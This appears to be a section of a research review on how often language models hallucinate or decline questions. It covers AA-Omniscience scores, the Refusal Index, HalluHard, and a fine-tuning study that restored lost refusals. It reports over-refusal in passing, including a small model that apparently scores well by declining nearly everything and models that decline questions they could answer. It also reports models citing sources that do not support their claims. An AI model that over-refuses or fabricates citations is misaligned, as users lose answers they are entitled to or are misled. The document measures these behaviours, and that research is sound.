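Companies often take a finished chat model and fine-tune it again for a narrower task. In *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B on HotpotQA, a dataset of questions with definite answers. The model became much less likely to decline questions with false premises. Because the researchers compared the model before and after this training, the result is good evidence that fine-tuning can remove refusals taught by earlier training.

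They argue that the model could still detect its ignorance but had lost the habit of expressing it. A probe fitted to the original model's activity still separated answerable from unanswerable questions after the new training. When they then trained the model on examples of declining, it recovered much of its earlier tendency to decline within 60 training steps. Neither result is conclusive. The questions differed in whether they contained a false premise, so the probe may have detected that rather than anything about the model's own knowledge. The quick recovery could also mean that declining such questions is easy to learn from scratch. Comparing the model with one that had never learned to decline would help to settle this.

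Shi and colleagues then tried a direct repair. They identified neurons that mattered for declining to answer but not for the new task, restored their earlier values, and adjusted them to work with the rest of the network. To measure the result, they subtracted the refusal rate on answerable questions from the rate on unanswerable ones and averaged the difference over five test sets. The repair raised this average from 31 to 43 points, with almost no loss of accuracy on HotpotQA.

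When the researchers restored the same number of randomly chosen neurons and made the same adjustment, the difference still rose to 36 points, so nearly half of the improvement did not depend on finding the right neurons. The experiment shows that undoing part of the later training can bring refusals back, but it is weaker evidence that a particular set of neurons controls them. The researchers estimate that their method recovered only about a third of the honesty the model had lost.

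## How often do current models decline when they should?

Most published figures on current models come from tests that sort each reply into right, wrong or declined. Suppose a model gets 50 of 100 questions right, gets 10 wrong and declines 40. Its accuracy is 50%, and wrong answers make up 10% of all its replies. A third figure, the hallucination rate, leaves out the questions that the model got right. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a results page from a company that tests AI models, defines it as

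incorrect / (incorrect + partial answers + not attempted)

For this model the rate is 10 out of 50, or 20%. The page also gives a net score of 40, which is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, with declining counted as zero.

The hallucination rate counts every wrong answer as one the model should have declined, which penalizes models that know a lot. Suppose two models answer only when they have a 90% chance of being right. The first is that confident on 50 of 100 questions, so it gets 45 right and 5 wrong and declines the rest. Its hallucination rate is 5 out of the 55 questions it didn't get right, or 9%. The second is that confident on all 100, so it gets 90 right and 10 wrong and declines none. Its rate is 10 out of 10, or 100%. Both models follow the same policy, but the second is far more useful because it answers twice as many questions correctly.

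The rate also doesn't measure over-refusal, so a model that declined everything would score a perfect 0%. The lowest rate on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page for the first version of this test is 1%, from MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion parameters. Models of that size store few obscure facts, so it presumably scored well by declining nearly everything.

### The latest results

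*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced the test with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six fields, including law, health and software engineering. A language model wrote the questions from academic and industry sources, and the tested models answer from memory. In October 2026 Artificial Analysis replaced this set with version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the company dropped questions that had become too easy and 600 that it had published, and added new ones. Scores on the two versions are therefore not comparable. Version 1.1 also has public questions, but models do about as well on the private ones, so there is no sign that they have memorised the public set.

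Claude Fable 5.2, from Anthropic, has the highest net score on version 1.1, at 67, and the highest accuracy, at 79%. It must therefore get about 12% of the questions wrong and decline or partly answer the other 9%. That makes its hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among the questions it fails to get right, about 57%.

Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, describes this as the lowest among models that get at least 45% of the questions right. If Carbon does get at least 45% right, it gives wrong answers to at most 2.3% of all questions. Whether it does better than Fable depends on how heavily errors are penalized. Even with an accuracy of only 45%, Carbon would score higher if a wrong answer lost more than about 3.5 times as many points as a right answer earned.

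A single model can also have more than one rate. When Google announced Carbon in October, *Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, retaking the world's no. 1 spot* (Franzen, 2026) reported that it had a higher hallucination rate than Argon, the previous Gemini 4 model. The 4% on the current page is for Carbon's medium reasoning setting, while *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) gave launch results for the high setting. The amount of reasoning may explain the difference, but the published figures don't establish this.

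Models have improved greatly on this kind of test. When Jackson and colleagues published the original 6,000 questions in November 2025, the best net score was 4.8, and only three models scored above zero. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra later scored 44 on the same version.

### Is the difference knowledge or training?

In the first version of the test, models with similar accuracy had different hallucination rates, so hallucination does not depend only on how much a model knows. The accuracy figures in the table come from Artificial Analysis. The hallucination rate for Gemini 3 Pro comes from The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, and the other two come from the newsletter writer karozieminski. The last two columns follow from these figures.

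| Model | Right | Hallucination rate | Wrong, of all questions | Declined or partly right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56% | 88% | 39% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55% | 50% | 22.5% | 22.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57% | 86% | 37% | 6% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro got almost as many questions right as its predecessor but gave far fewer wrong answers. Gemini 3 Pro answered more questions correctly than Gemini 2.5 Pro, but The Decoder reports a hallucination rate of 88% for both. Knowledge and the tendency to decline changed separately between these versions, which suggests that the tendency depends largely on how developers train a model to respond.

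In November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) attributed the high net scores of Anthropic's models mainly to low hallucination rates, and those of OpenAI's and xAI's models mainly to accuracy.

However, two models with the same accuracy may not know the same amount. A model that guesses at every question will get some guesses right, so a model that declines more often but is equally accurate probably knows more. Gemini 3.1 Pro may therefore have improved both in how much it knows and in how often it declines when it should.

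These results also can't show which part of training made the difference. Developers keep their training methods secret, and Google could have increased refusals by changing the example answers, the rewards, the pretraining data or the way the model reasons before it replies. The controlled experiments on rewards show that a penalty for errors can increase refusals in small open models, but they don't show that Google used one. To find the cause in a commercial model, someone would have to train two versions that differed in only one of these ways and publish both results.

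### Do refusals track errors?

A model can lower its hallucination rate by recognising what it does not know, or just by declining more of everything. To tell these apart, we need to know what the model would have answered if it had not declined. In October 2025, Pan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?*, proposed a way to find out with two passes through the same questions:

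1. The model may answer or decline each question.
2. The researchers ask the declined questions again with a prompt that requires an answer, and check whether each answer is right.

The model that got 50 questions right, got 10 wrong and declined 40 made errors on 17% of the 60 questions it answered. The table shows three possible results of the second pass.

| Result on the 40 declined questions | Error rate on declined questions | Error rate on answered questions | Refusal Index |
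|---|---|---|---|
| 4 right, 36 wrong | 90% | 17% | about 0.9 |
| 20 right, 20 wrong | 50% | 17% | about 0.5 |
| 33 right, 7 wrong | 18% | 17% | about 0 |

In the top row, the model mostly declined questions it would have got wrong. In the bottom row, its choice of which 40 questions to decline was no better than random. All three models have the same accuracy, hallucination rate and net score on the first pass.

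The last column summarizes the result with Pan and colleagues' Refusal Index, which is the rank correlation between a question's chance of being declined and its chance of being answered wrongly. The index is 1 if the model is always more likely to decline a question that it is more likely to get wrong, and 0 if the two chances are unrelated.

Two passes give only yes-or-no outcomes, not chances, so the researchers have to estimate the correlation. They assume that each question has a hidden score for reluctance and another for difficulty, that the two scores follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ, and that the model declines or errs when the relevant score passes a threshold. They find the ρ that best fits the four counts (declined or answered, right or wrong) and convert it to a rank correlation:

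Refusal Index = (6/π) × arcsin(ρ/2)

Pan and colleagues tested the Refusal Index by giving five open models four system prompts that encouraged more or less caution. The refusal rate varied widely between prompts, with a standard deviation that averaged 39% of its mean, compared with 9% for the Refusal Index. Telling a model to be more careful therefore made it decline more often, but did little to improve its choice of which questions to decline. Gemma 3 12B was a partial exception, as its Refusal Index had a standard deviation of 23% of the mean.

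The index also agreed well with a method that needs much more computation because it samples 100 replies to each question. But the index did not rank models very consistently across tests. It scored 0.47 on a scale where 1 means identical rankings, while accuracy scored 0.87. The index was more consistent than the other measures only after the researchers removed the effects of accuracy and refusal rate. It then scored 0.49, compared with 0.30 to 0.39 for the other measures and 0.25 for random rankings.

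Across 16 models, accuracy accounted for only about a quarter of the variation in the index. A model's developer was a better predictor of its score. Claude models scored highest, and most Qwen models scored higher than their accuracy predicted, while the Gemini, GPT-4.1 and GLM-4.5 models scored lower than predicted. On questions drawn from Wikipedia, the five open models with separately reported scores averaged 0.48, close to the middle row of the table. These models were far from declining at random, but they also declined many questions they could have answered.

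The second pass demands an answer, which may change how the model responds, so the forced answers may not be the ones the model withheld in the first pass. A high index also doesn't necessarily mean that a model declines based on its own knowledge, because it could score fairly well by declining questions that are hard for any model.

The models in this study date from 2024 and 2025, so the differences between developers may no longer hold. The same test would be useful for Gemini 4 Carbon. If Carbon's accuracy is near 45%, it declines or only partly answers about half of the questions, and its hallucination rate does not measure how many of those it could have answered correctly.

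### Longer answers and conversations

Each AA-Omniscience question calls for a single fact, which makes declining easier than it is partway through a long answer. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tests longer answers with 950 opening questions about law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. A second language model plays the user and writes two follow-up questions in each conversation. Every prompt includes an instruction to cite sources for factual claims.

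For the first three subjects, a program takes five claims from each reply, searches the web and reads the cited sources, including PDFs. It counts a claim as a hallucination if the reference is wrong or the source does not support the claim. For example, one model cited a real paper about SimpleQA but wrote that the test covers time-sensitive knowledge, when the paper requires answers that don't change over time. For programming, the program checks the whole reply for invented packages or functions.

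The table shows results for two models without web search and with it. The last two columns cover only the questions about research papers.

| Model | Hallucination rate, all subjects | Wrong reference | Claim not supported by source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 54% → 38% | 28% → 6% | 74% → 52% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60% → 30% | 39% → 7% | 84% → 30% |

Search nearly eliminated wrong references, but the models still often attributed claims to sources that did not contain them. Search did not help in every subject. With search, Opus 4.5's rate on programming rose from 26% to 29%, and GPT-5.2's rate on legal questions rose from 34% to 36%.

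These rates cannot be compared with those from AA-Omniscience. HalluHard divides by the number of claims a model makes, so a refusal changes neither the numerator nor the denominator. It also counts a true statement as a hallucination if the cited source does not support it. The instruction to cite sources puts pressure on a model without search access to give a source even when it does not know one. The automatic judge is also imperfect. On about 120 claims, it agreed with two human annotators 88% of the time on whether the source supported the claim, while the annotators agreed with each other 93% of the time.

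Hallucination rates tended to rise in later turns on the three subjects that require citations. Fan and colleagues suggest that models build on their own earlier mistakes, and found that 3% to 20% of the wrong references in the first reply reappeared later. But the follow-up questions also differed from the opening ones, so part of the rise may come from harder questions. In programming, the rate fell over the conversation, apparently because the requests became narrower.

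The researchers also wrote 350 short questions to see when models decline. Some asked about invented artworks and research papers, and others used the same templates to ask about real but obscure ones, such as papers with fewer than 50 citations. Models tended to decline the questions about invented works but make up answers about the obscure ones. Fan and colleagues suggest that a real work leaves enough of a trace in the training data to encourage a guess. This resembles Haiku's mistake about Andrej Karpathy, where a familiar name seems to have suppressed the refusal. A test that asks only about invented things will therefore tend to overstate how well a model declines.

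Models also declined much more often on these short questions than in the long conversations. The two sets differ in subject and instructions too, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of length. But it shows that a model's refusal rate on short questions is a poor guide to what it does when a user asks for a detailed explanation with sources.

Reasoning had mixed effects. On the short questions, GPT-5.2 declined more often with reasoning than without it, while DeepSeek's models declined less often. In the legal conversations, reasoning at the highest setting cut GPT-5.2's hallucination rate from 46% to 26%, but Claude Opus 4.5 stayed at about 45% at every setting. Models that reasoned more also tended to make more claims and cite more sources, which gave them more chances to be wrong.

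### Models that can search

Google's factuality benchmark has separate parts for answering from memory and answering with web search. The accuracy figures in the table come from Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy*.

| Model | From memory | With search |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4% | 83.8% |
| GPT-5 | 55.8% | 77.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.6% | 73.2% |

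The gap between the best and worst of these models shrinks from 46 points to 11. The two parts use different questions, so each model's rise doesn't directly measure how much search helps it. But a model that does poorly from memory can come close to the others when it can look things up.

Knowing when to decline may be harder, however, when the documents do not contain the answer. Pan and colleagues gave five open models texts that contradicted one another or left out the needed information. The average Refusal Index was 0.24 with contradictory texts and 0.32 with incomplete ones, compared with 0.48 for questions answered from memory. Because the questions about these texts had no right answer, the researchers had to mix them with ordinary ones to compute the index, so the first two figures reflect both kinds of question.
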